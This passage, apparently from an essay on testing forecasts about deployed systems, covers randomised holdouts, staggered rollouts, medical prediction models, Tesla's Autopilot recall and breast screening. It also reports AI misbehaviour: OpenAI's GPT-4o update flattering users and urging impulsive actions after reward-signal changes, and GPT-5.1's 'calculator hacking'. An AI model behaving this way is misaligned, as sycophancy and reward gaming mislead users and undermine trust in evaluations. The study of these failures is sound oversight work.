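*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports the objection, which it traces to Henshel, that continuous reactions are socially unrealistic and that the 1954 result therefore rarely applies. A reaction might instead jump at a threshold. Suppose newspapers print a warning whenever the agency's forecast is 10 or more, and claimants ignore the forecast unless they do. The warning cuts the unchecked share from 60 to 30 per cent. Every forecast below 10 is then followed by 12 harmful errors, and every forecast of 10 or more by 6, so no single forecast can be right.

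Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasts can still be right on average if the forecaster randomises. Each month, the agency could publish 10 with probability 1/3 and 9.99 with probability 2/3. The average forecast and the average result would both be about 10, since (6 + 12 + 12)/3 = 10. The proof assumes that outcomes are bounded, that forecasts affect only the outcomes and not the features the forecaster relies on, and that people keep reacting in the same way. It does not assume that outcomes change continuously with the forecast. A forecaster can learn such forecasts from experience, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√*n* after *n* observations.

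The result is weaker than it sounds. Perdomo also shows that forecasts of this kind can match outcomes on average in a very demanding sense and yet explain none of the variation in them. In the newspaper example, the randomised forecasts have an average squared error of about 8, compared with about 4 for always publishing 9.99. Being right on average over a hundred forecasts is also little assurance to a developer who makes one forecast per release.

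#### What the agency should publish

Accuracy may not be the right aim when publishing a forecast itself reduces harm. With the original, continuous response, publishing 12 leads to fewer harmful errors than publishing the self-confirming 8.6, and publishing 20 would reduce them to 4. An agency that cared only about this month's harm would always publish the most alarming forecast. Claimants would presumably notice eventually and start ignoring the forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention work by Góis and others on how inaccurate predictions reduce trust in the forecaster and so change the effect of later predictions.

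The agency could avoid this problem by depositing its forecast under seal until the window closes. That would make it a private prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense, and a fair test of the developers' understanding, but claimants would lose a warning they could have used. A conditional forecast is better. The agency can announce that it expects 20 serious errors per 100,000, of which 12 will do harm if claimants leave 60 per cent of answers unchecked and about 7 if they leave 36 per cent unchecked. It then monitors the unchecked share along with the errors. Even if claimants change their behaviour in response to the announcement, the agency can still be proved wrong about how the number of harmful errors depends on the unchecked share.

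### When a harmful model looks accurate

A prediction sometimes comes true because of the decisions people base on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that in such cases a medical model can harm patients and still pass an accuracy check.

In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to it.

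Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. When the hospital treated everyone, 60 of those with slow-growing tumours and 40 of those with fast-growing tumours survived for six months. Under the new rule, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours still survive, because the treatment made no difference to them, but only 20 of those with fast-growing tumours do, so using the model leads to 20 more deaths within six months.

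The hospital then checks the model's *discrimination*, its ability to rank patients correctly. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In these figures, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the hospital has withheld treatment from the patients the model had ranked lower.

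Conversely, a model's measured accuracy can fall because the model is helping. Suppose that, without treatment, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks. A hospital that previously gave nobody a preventive drug uses the model to give it to the high-risk group, and their heart attacks fall to 15. The model's AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. If the hospital withdrew the model because of this drop, 15 more patients would have heart attacks.

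van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple case. The model uses one yes-or-no feature. Doctors previously treated everybody or nobody, the new rule treats only one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. Under these conditions, if doctors treat the patients with the better prognosis and the treatment never worsens anyone's prognosis, the AUC cannot fall. The new rule does harm if it takes treatment away from a group that the treatment helped. In this simple case, the direction of a change in AUC can even reveal whether the model did harm, but only to someone who knows what doctors were doing before.

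| Earlier practice | New rule | A rise in AUC means | A fall in AUC means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat those likely to do well | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat those likely to do well | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

In real hospitals, doctors seldom treat everyone or no one, and models use many features. The theory does not settle these cases, but in the numerical experiments, some models were harmful despite good discrimination, even without extreme differences in how well the treatment worked for different patients.

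*Calibration* is a different check. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40 per cent chance of survival, 40 per cent survive. The radiotherapy model would fail this check, since only 20 per cent of the patients with fast-growing tumours now live six months. But the useful heart model would also fail, because it predicts 30 heart attacks and only 15 occur. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment has no effect. A model meant to improve decisions has therefore not improved patients' outcomes if it passes the check both times.

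A rule based on predictions can also stop doctors from finding out that it is wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that decides who may receive ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. The model excludes patients with a predicted survival below 10 per cent, who might include people who have had a stem-cell transplant. Going without ECMO may then lower their survival. If ECMO improves enough to save such patients, nobody will notice, because none of them receive it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that this loss of learning is a problem even when the prediction doesn't alter the outcome. When a patient dies because doctors withdrew treatment, the record seems to confirm the prognosis, even if the patient would have died anyway.

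The same paper gives four conditions for a self-fulfilling prophecy: people find the prediction credible, they act on it, their actions affect the outcome, and the prediction comes true as a result. The benefits assistant can meet all four. Suppose it tells 1,000 people that they probably don't qualify for a grant, and 900 of them believe it and don't apply, so they get no grant. Of the 100 who apply, 30 succeed. The agency's records show that 970 of the 1,000 received no grant, which makes the assistant look 97 per cent accurate, but 30 per cent of those who applied were eligible. Those 100 may have had unusually strong cases, so the true share of wrong answers could be much lower than 30 per cent, but the 97 per cent figure is not evidence that it is. Statisticians call this a problem of selective labels, because the truth is known only for some people. *Performative Prediction with Selective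 Labels* (2026) brings this problem into the framework of Perdomo and colleagues.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in a preprint of their paper, criticised guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency for concentrating on predictive performance after deployment. They wanted hospitals to consider monitoring changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes too. They also warned that comparing outcomes before and after a release can mislead, because other policies may change at the same time, and they preferred trials that give the model to some care-givers at random. For the benefits agency, monitoring treatment would mean recording how many people apply for the grant after the assistant advises them, and monitoring outcomes would mean counting the eligible people who never receive it. It could estimate that number by having its advisers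 reassess a random sample of the 900 who gave up.

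## Deployment designs that test expectations while users adapt

Suppose that 5 per cent of claimants who could appeal against a benefits decision missed the deadline last year. The agency predicts that 4 per cent will miss it once the assistant is live, and 4 per cent do. But in the month the assistant went live, the agency also started printing the deadline in bold at the top of its letters. If the rate also fell from 5 to 4 per cent among claimants without the assistant, the prediction came true although the assistant made no difference.

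The agency's earlier expectations compared an observed rate with the rate the developers had predicted. That works well for the assistant's answers. But what claimants do with those answers also depends on letters, benefit rates, newspapers and other claimants, so it is better to test whether the developers correctly predicted the difference from what would have happened otherwise.

### Predicting a difference

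Let Y₁ be the share of claimants who miss the deadline when the assistant is available, and Y₀ the share who miss it when it isn't. The new expectation is about Y₀ − Y₁. Nobody can observe both shares for the same claimants in the same month, so the agency needs to estimate Y₀ from a *holdout group* of people or offices that it leaves without the assistant. It should choose this group at random where it can, because claimants who seek out the assistant may be better organised than the rest and so miss fewer deadlines even without it.

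In this form, the expectation might read:

> We will offer the assistant to 20,000 randomly chosen claimants who have just received a decision they can appeal, and leave another 20,000 with the telephone line. At least 200 fewer people in the first group will miss the appeal deadline. If the difference is below 130, we were wrong.

If 1,000 people in the holdout group miss the deadline, the developers expect at most 800 to miss it in the group offered the assistant. The test would wrongly refute a correct prediction about 4 per cent of the time. It would almost always detect an assistant that made no difference, and about three-quarters of the time it would detect one that helped half as much as predicted. The agency has to count everyone who was offered the assistant, including those who ignored the offer, because leaving them out would again skew the comparison towards better-organised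 claimants.

The comparison includes the user response without anyone having to model it. If claimants with the assistant stop looking up deadlines for themselves, any deadlines they miss as a result count against it. But the total doesn't show whether the developers understood why the assistant helps. A conditional expectation can test that:

> If fewer than 80 of the 200 claimants we interview acted on an answer without checking it, at least 200 fewer people will miss the deadline. If 80 or more did, at least 100 fewer people will miss it.

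A difference below 130 refutes the expectation in the first case, and a difference below 30 refutes it in the second. The cases divide at 40 per cent unchecked use, stated as an interview count so that nobody can argue later about whether the condition held. Without the second sentence, the developers could have escaped refutation whenever claimants became careless. A team could exploit such an omission by choosing a condition that it expects to fail, so the condition needs its own forecast too.

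The agency can't soundly test the conditional expectation by comparing claimants who checked the assistant's answers with those who didn't. Chance determined who was offered the assistant but not who checked its answers, and careful people probably miss fewer deadlines whatever advice they get.

### Holding some users back at random

The agency draws the two groups before anyone contacts it, offers the assistant to one group, and counts missed deadlines in its own records after the last deadline has passed. The result can refute a prediction about the effect of offering the assistant to these people over this period.

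The main threat is that users influence one another. Suppose a quarter of the holdout group get the assistant's advice from a friend or neighbour, and it helps them as much as if they had used the assistant directly. The expected difference would shrink from 200 to 150, and about 31 per cent of the time the agency would wrongly conclude that the developers had overestimated the assistant.

The groups also share a telephone line. If half the callers switch to the assistant, the holdout group waits less and may get better advice than if the assistant had not been released, so the comparison understates the benefit. If the agency dismisses some of its telephone advisers on release day, the holdout group gets worse service than before, and the assistant looks better than it is. The agency therefore has to keep the old service unchanged until the test ends.

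Assigning whole offices to one group or the other reduces the exchange of advice between the groups. Claimants at one office have the same staff and similar rents, so their results resemble one another, and each extra claimant adds less evidence. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of claimants per office and ρ is the correlation between two claimants at the same office. With 40 offices of 1,000 claimants each, a ρ of only 0.002 triples the variance. The refuting difference then has to fall from below 130 to below 82, and the chance of catching a useless assistant drops from almost certain to about 86 per cent. That is a reasonable price if friends and neighbours really do pass on a lot of advice, and a waste if they don't.

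A holdout group is also open to an ethical objection. If the developers are right, about 200 of the 20,000 people in it will miss a deadline that they would have met with the assistant. The usual defence is that nobody knows beforehand whether the assistant will help, and it could equally do harm. This defence weakens as evidence accumulates, so the agency should promise to open the assistant to the holdout group if the test goes well. The agency can also hold back fewer people. With 4,000 of the 40,000 claimants in the group, about 40 would miss a deadline for lack of the assistant instead of 200, and there would still be an 87 per cent chance of detecting that a useless assistant doesn't work.

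### Staggering the rollout across offices

An agency that won't deny anyone the assistant can still randomly choose which offices get it first. In the table below, the assistant lowers the rate of missed deadlines by one percentage point. In April the government changes a benefit, and the resulting confusion raises the rate by one point in every office.

| Offices | February | March | April | May |
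|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant from March | 5% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Assistant from April | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Assistant from May | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

The share of claimants who missed the deadline stayed at 5 per cent in the offices that started using the assistant in April, but rose to 6 per cent in the offices still waiting for it. Comparing the two groups shows a benefit that the first group's figures alone would not. A staggered rollout can therefore refute a prediction about the assistant even when something else changes at the same time, as long as the other change affects all the offices alike.

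A staggered rollout is less good at handling effects that change as the novelty wears off. Suppose the assistant's benefit is one point in an office's first month, half a point in the second and nothing in the third, because claimants start careful and become careless. Between April and May, the figure falls from 6 to 5 per cent in offices that started in May and rises from 5.5 to 6 per cent in those that started in March. An analyst who uses the March offices as the comparison would credit the assistant with a benefit of 1.5 points, although it never exceeded one point. The agency can avoid this error by comparing new offices only with those still waiting for the assistant, and by making a separate prediction for each month of use.

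By May, however, every office has the assistant, so the agency can compare the March offices with waiting offices for only two months. It couldn't test a prediction that the benefit will last six months. Delaying the final group of offices until autumn would lengthen the comparison, but it would also bring back the objection to withholding the assistant.

### Switching the system on and off

Some effects reach everyone at once. If the agency predicts that its assistant will shorten telephone queues, it can test this by switching the assistant on and off for the whole country, in a random order of days or weeks, and comparing the average wait in the on and off periods. A holdout group would not reveal the effect, because its members would wait in the same queue as everyone else.

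The weakness of this design is that effects carry over from one period to the next. Suppose callers wait 30 minutes when the assistant has been off for a while and 20 minutes when it has been on for a while. On the first day after a change, the wait is 25 minutes, because some people who would have called already got an answer while the assistant was on, or are still waiting for one from when it was off. If the agency tosses a coin each morning to set the assistant on or off, half of the days follow a day with the opposite setting. The average waits are then 22.5 and 27.5 minutes, so a 10-minute benefit looks like 5. The agency would find the full 10 minutes if it switched weekly and excluded Mondays, but it would then have only 26 periods to compare in half a year.

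Switching the assistant on and off each day can refute a prediction about queues or workload, but it is a poor way to test one about habits, because trust lasts longer than a day. Claimants who have learned to rely on the assistant don't lose that habit on a day when the agency turns it off, and some who find it missing may never come back.

### Releasing in stages with a new forecast each time

Many developers already release a system to a small share of users and then expand. To turn this into a test, the agency has to write a new forecast before each stage, based on what it has just learned, and use the result to decide whether to go ahead with the next stage. A series of forecasts can refute the developers' account of how people adapt, because a wrong account should lead to wrong forecasts in later stages even if the first happens to be right.

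Short stages can hide adaptation completely. Suppose the agency admits 1,000 claimants, then expands to 10,000, 100,000 and a million, spending two weeks at each stage. Each claimant's unchecked use climbs from 25 towards 60 per cent at the same pace as in the earlier example. After two weeks, the first thousand have reached 32 per cent. At the end of each later stage, nine-tenths of users have had the assistant for only two weeks, so the average is 32 per cent again. The agency would conclude that its users weren't adapting, but six months after everyone had joined, the share would be about 58 per cent.

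The developer can solve this by following the first thousand users separately. Their rate reaches about 37 per cent after four weeks and 41 per cent after six, so a prediction of 41 would be more accurate than the baseline of "no change from the last stage". If the first thousand are volunteers, they are probably keener on the assistant than other people, and their behaviour is a poor guide to everyone else's. If the agency instead admits people at random, the first thousand are representative, and those still waiting can serve as a holdout group.

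### Tesla's stronger warnings

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to supervise it constantly. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA, the regulator that investigated Waymo, analysed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and found 467 relevant to whether drivers were supervising Autopilot. At least 13 crashes were fatal and involved apparent misuse that NHTSA considered foreseeable.

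NHTSA reasoned that drivers expected more from Autopilot than it could do. The system was easy to engage and did a lot of the steering, which gave drivers confidence, but its checks on whether they were paying attention were weak. In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 affected vehicles to install new software. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis, but wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that additional controls and alerts would "further encourage" drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road. The new software made alerts more prominent, monitored drivers more closely after they engaged Autopilot, and suspended Autopilot for a week if they repeatedly ignored the warnings. The report gives no estimate of how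 much misuse or how many crashes the changes would prevent, and no date for checking the results.

Four months later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes after the update (the agency had counted 20), its preliminary tests, and the fact that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

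| Type of crash | Before the recall | Cars with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hits something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Car leaves the road on a slippery surface | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver turns off the steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The remedy may have reduced crashes even though the proportions are almost identical, because halving all three types would leave the proportions unchanged. Even if it had halved only the frontal crashes, there would still be about a one in ten chance that nine or more of the 20 were frontal. Judging the remedy from the totals would require the distance driven, because the two columns cover different periods and different numbers of cars.

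NHTSA knew this, and its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), seems to be an attempt to reconstruct a comparative test afterwards. NHTSA asked for weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without the remedy, and for mileage without Autopilot. For each of the remedy's five parts, it also asked whether Tesla had calculated "a predicted effectiveness percentage" for crashes, and how. If Tesla had put such figures in its recall report, NHTSA could have checked them.

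The letter also describes a test of the mechanism. With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's engineers could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The remedy had other parts, and most drivers presumably don't cover the camera, so this doesn't show that the remedy failed. But a prediction that drivers will respond to earlier warnings depends on the warnings coming earlier. Phil Koopman, who helped write the narrower definition of safety performance indicators, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

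Tesla sends its software over the air and planned to update some cars before others, so it could easily have staggered the rollout by lot without making the last cars wait any longer. The comparison group of cars without the update soon shrank. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) gives 1,821,966 updated vehicles in the first quarterly report, about 90 per cent of the total, and 2,007,492 by the end of 2025. The cars left for comparison may have unusual owners or hardware.

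A test based only on crashes would have been slow, though. Suppose Tesla had predicted that the remedy would halve these crashes, and had updated a randomly chosen half of the fleet. If the remedy did nothing, the test would have needed about 60 crashes across both halves to have an 80% chance of refuting the prediction. NHTSA counted 20 crashes in about 19 weeks, so at that rate the test would have taken more than a year. Few people would accept leaving a million cars without a safety fix for that long.

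Tesla could get an answer sooner by measuring drivers' attention, as long as the update doesn't affect the measure itself. NHTSA asked how many warnings drivers had received with and without the update, but that number could rise either because drivers were less attentive or because the update made the car warn them more readily. A better measure would be how long drivers take to respond to a warning, and randomly delaying the update for some drivers by a few weeks might be enough to test a prediction about it.

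If Autopilot locks out its least attentive drivers for a week, crashes on Autopilot should fall, but those people are still driving without it. A fair prediction would therefore cover all crashes per car, whether Autopilot was on or off.

Tesla also kept changing the system. It adjusted the sensitivity of the new attention checks after the recall, and released separate updates to reduce skidding crashes and collisions in turning lanes, so a fall in skidding crashes could be due to an update outside the recall. NHTSA asked Tesla for the expected and actual crash reduction from each of these updates, and gave it until 4 September 2024 to supply the attachments to its answer (NHTSA, 2024). Two years later, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

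NHTSA closed a different Tesla investigation on simpler evidence. The EV Report describes a power steering fault in which excess voltage damaged a circuit board. NHTSA found that complaints fell after a software update and closed the case, citing the recall. A before-and-after comparison is more convincing for this fault than for a change that relies on warning drivers, who may respond to the warnings or learn to get round them.

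### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it aimed to please people. Besides giving compliments, it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

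Unlike Tesla, OpenAI had run a randomised comparison before the release. It gave the new version to a small number of users chosen at random (an A/B test), and the results suggested that they liked it. Its offline tests, which score a model's replies to fixed prompts, generally looked good as well. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the A/B and offline results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

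The A/B test was well designed but measured the wrong outcome. People often like being agreed with, so a flattering model should do well in a test of whether users like it. A favorable result could refute the expectation that users will dislike the new version, but not the expectation that it won't flatter them.

The training made matters worse. OpenAI adjusts such models by reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that score well on several signals, and this update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A small change in weights can be enough. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.6 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on ratings, the totals are

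honest: 0.7 − 0.1*w*

flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The training favours the flattering reply when the weight *w* exceeds 0.25, so a developer who raised *w* from 0.2 to 0.3 would reverse which reply it favours. If users' approval is both a training signal and the measure of success, whatever the training has exaggerated will tend to pass the test.

The other problem was that users' reactions can change over time. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. In a passage quoted by a forum post also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A brief trial can record only users' first reaction to praise, which may be pleasant on the first day but tiresome or harmful after a month.

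After the release, OpenAI monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals for two days. By Sunday, 27 April, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. However, OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the release process.

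The following expectation would probably have caught the problem in the A/B test:

> We will sample 2,000 conversations from each group in which the user states a false belief or a risky plan. Graders who do not know which version replied will count the replies that endorse the belief or plan. The new version will endorse no more than the old one. If it endorses at least 32 more, this prediction was wrong.

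If the old version endorsed 10 per cent of such statements, this test would give a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time, and it would almost certainly detect a rise to 15 per cent. OpenAI has enough users for this sample, since even one in a thousand was half a million people a week. To keep the groups comparable, OpenAI should select conversations using only what users wrote before the model's first reply, because a flattering model may encourage people to say more foolish things later.

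OpenAI had good reason to think of this expectation in advance. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. A developer with such a document can predict that each behaviour it discourages will be no more common than before. OpenAI also had a history to compare with, since Willison (2025) pointed out in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates.

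OpenAI could have turned the expert testers' unease into a prediction too, by asking each tester who felt that something was off what users would complain about within a week. Even a vague answer, such as "it agrees with me too much", would have given the team a type of complaint to count. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative, and that it has begun adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

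### A randomised trial in Swedish breast screening

The MASAI trial, whose main results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026, made a randomised comparison and measured an outcome that mattered to the people affected. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored each image for risk. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

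The researchers chose the rate of *interval cancers* as their main outcome in advance. Doctors find these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, and some of them were missed by the screening. The trial was to test the expectation that the rate with AI would be no more than 20 per cent above the rate without it.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
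| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is just below the limit of 1.2, so the result supported the expectation. The count was lower with AI, but the result did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. An interval from 0.9 to 1.4 would have left the question open, and only an interval entirely above 1.2 would have refuted the expectation at this standard.

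The workload result came much sooner. Radiologists did about 44 per cent fewer readings with AI and found 29 per cent more cancers. Patients could not have fully relied on these results alone, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Counting interval cancers helps check whether fewer readings let dangerous tumours through, but the researchers had to follow the women for two years to do it.

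Even this design can miss some effects of adaptation. The trial assigned women rather than radiologists to the two groups, and radiologists from the same screening programme read images for both. If working with the AI system made them better or worse at reading without it, results in the standard group would change too, and the comparison would miss that part of the effect. The trial also enrolled women for only about 20 months, beginning when the system was new to the programme. A hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists will still catch the system's mistakes after five years needs to state a separate expectation, and could test it by having them read a random sample of images without AI every year.

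## Who states the expectation and who checks it

The benefits agency's developers predicted at most 20 seriously wrong answers per 100,000. Their colleagues keep the logs, draw the sample, run the screening model and pay the advisers, and the agency's press office will announce the result. All of them work for the agency, which wants the assistant to succeed. OpenAI was in the same position with GPT-5.4, since it chose the categories, wrote the graders, held the conversations and published the results.

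This can matter even if nobody lies. If the true error rate is 40 per 100,000, the agency's test should refute the prediction 97 per cent of the time. But if the advisers give the assistant the benefit of the doubt on three in every ten real errors, the average confirmed count falls from 40 to 28, and the chance of refutation falls to about 45 per cent.

An outsider can catch this in a few hours. Suppose the screening model flagged 428 answers, and the advisers confirmed 28 as errors and dismissed the other 400, 12 of which were real errors. Someone from a welfare-rights charity could re-read a random 200 of the dismissed answers in about seven hours. She would find about six errors, which implies about 12 among all 400 and about 40 in total, counting the 28 confirmed. But she can do this only if the agency shows her the answers. If she had to test the assistant on the website with her own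 questions, even 1,000 of them would probably turn up no serious errors.

### What a public register fixes

A public register can prove the date and wording of a developer's prediction. Williams and colleagues deposited OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the Open Science Framework, a repository that many scientists use for preregistration. The March and April versions are both dated, so OpenAI could not later present its April forecasts as the March ones.

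The date doesn't show what the forecasters already knew. This matters for the April forecasts because OpenAI held the outcome data by then. An outside body could have vouched that nobody had looked at the data, for example by holding the only key to it until the forecasts were submitted.

Entering numbers in a register doesn't verify them either. OpenAI's entry gave the wrong rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.2, and finding the mistake required access to the model's production data.

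Companies can also choose which forecasts to talk about. A company that registers five forecasts, each with an even chance of coming true, has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success to announce. A register prevents this only if outsiders can see that all five exist. Even a forecast that has to stay secret until the window closes should therefore have a public entry number and a date by which the company must report the outcome.

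Even a company that intends to report the outcome may be unable to, as OpenAI was with its GPT-5.5 forecasts after it changed its simulation. A developer could deposit its graders and sampling code along with the forecast so that others can repeat the original measurement later.

### Predicting the results of tests nobody has run

A deployment forecast takes weeks to check. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), proposes an exam that a regulator could finish before release. In a *prediction evaluation*, a developer predicts the results of tests that it has not run. Chan, writing for the research organisation GovAI, imagines a country where developers need a licence to release certain high-risk models. A developer submits its model and its own test results, and the exam then has six steps:

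1. The regulator builds new tests of the same kind of task, with a wider variety of inputs.
2. It puts the developer in a monitored environment where it cannot run the new tests on the model.
3. It describes the tests to the developer in detail.
4. It asks whether the model will succeed at each one, yes or no.
5. The developer hands in its predictions.
6. The regulator compares them with what the model actually does.

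If the developer's tests covered one set of chemical weapons, for instance, the new tests could cover a different set. The regulator could also give the model tools that it lacked in the earlier tests, such as web search, because users will do the same after release. Either the developer or the regulator can run the tests in the last step, but Chan notes that a developer might alter the results to match its predictions.

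A score close to 50 per cent would suggest that the developer doesn't understand how its test results carry over to new situations. The exam needs enough questions to distinguish understanding from guessing. With 20 questions, a developer must get 15 right before the regulator can rule out guessing at the usual 5 per cent standard. A developer with a 70 per cent chance of getting each question right would reach that mark only 42 per cent of the time. With 100 questions, the pass mark is 59, and the same developer would almost always reach it.

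Guessing is too easy a standard to beat when most of the answers are the same. If a model fails 90 of 100 dangerous tasks, anyone can get 90 predictions right by saying it will fail every task. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group whose members know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. A developer that does no better than this group has the same problem as a deployment forecast that is no more accurate than assuming no change from the last model.

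After a poor score, the regulator could ask for more extensive tests or impose conditions such as stricter monitoring. It could also block release or further training until the developer meets requirements such as doing well in a later exam. Chan would make the response depend on how much harm the model could do, and thinks more research is needed on when each response is appropriate.

He is also unsure whether the exam is worth the trouble. A developer that doubts its tests could simply run more of them. If the model also appears safe in those, releasing it might be justified even though some of the results were surprising. But Chan points out that real conditions vary too much for anyone to test them all, so somebody will always have to extrapolate, and the exam measures how well they do it. It is probably most useful where a bad extrapolation would do great harm. The benefits agency might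 learn more by using the same time to run another 10,000 test questions.

Perhaps everybody predicts about equally badly. That would be worth knowing, but examining each developer separately would then have little point. Chan proposes finding out through low-stakes trials. Companies already test their models, so they could ask staff to predict the results first, and vary how much time, information or computing power the forecasters get. The same trials could show how much a regulator should conceal about its tests. If the regulator describes them too vaguely, even a developer that understands its model well will fail.

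Williams and colleagues cite Chan's proposal for prediction evaluations, and their forecasts apply the idea to real use, but OpenAI both chose what to forecast and scored the forecasts. A prediction evaluation has an independent examiner but covers less. Chan explains that predicting a model's behaviour in the world requires knowing which conditions it will meet and how it will behave in them. His proposal covers only the second, so a developer could pass the evaluation and still be wrong about what users will ask.

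### Penalties and the incentive to misstate

Underestimating a model's dangerous abilities usually does more harm than overestimating them, so a regulator might penalise it more heavily. Chan warns that this would reward exaggeration. Suppose a wrong "no" costs the developer nine points and a wrong "yes" costs one. If the developer thinks that the model will succeed at a task with probability *p*, answering "no" costs 9*p* points on average and answering "yes" costs 1 − *p*. "Yes" is the cheaper answer when

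9*p* > 1 − *p*

or whenever *p* is above 10 per cent. A developer that gives its model a 15 per cent chance at each of 100 tasks would therefore answer "yes" to all of them and expect to be wrong 85 times.

Chan offers two remedies. The regulator could mark the developer's reasoning as well as its answers, so that a high estimate with a vague justification counts for less than the same estimate with a good one. It could also penalise consistent overestimation across several exams. Another possibility is to ask for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and score them with a rule that rewards honest forecasts, such as the likelihood score OpenAI used. The regulator can then apply its extra caution to the release decision instead of the marks.

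For most developers, though, the release matters far more than the score. If a minister will approve any assistant with a forecast of 20 serious errors or fewer, a team that expects 25 has a reason to write 20. The minister can reduce this temptation by setting the limit for approval independently, for example at the telephone advisers' rate of 100, so that the team gains nothing by writing 20. If the team leader will lose her job when the forecast fails, she has a reason to write 60. The minister can reduce that temptation by treating a wrong forecast as a reason to investigate and punishing only teams that hide their results.

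### How far outsiders get without private logs

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay ones that people have agreed to publish. The WildChat dataset contains about a million such conversations, collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who shared them in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each of three models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 of these conversations at random and had the model write a new final reply to each. They then compared the rates of misbehaviour in the new replies with the real rates in ChatGPT.

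Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. WildChat-based forecasts of which of two models was better were correct 63.9 per cent of the time. This is clearly better than chance, and impressive for conversations two or three years old, but an outsider who used WildChat to check whether a new model had improved would be wrong more than a third of the time.

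Sheahan and Carroll ran a similar study with five models and found that 95 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110. The method did detect GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, which was about as common in WildChat conversations as it had been in ChatGPT.

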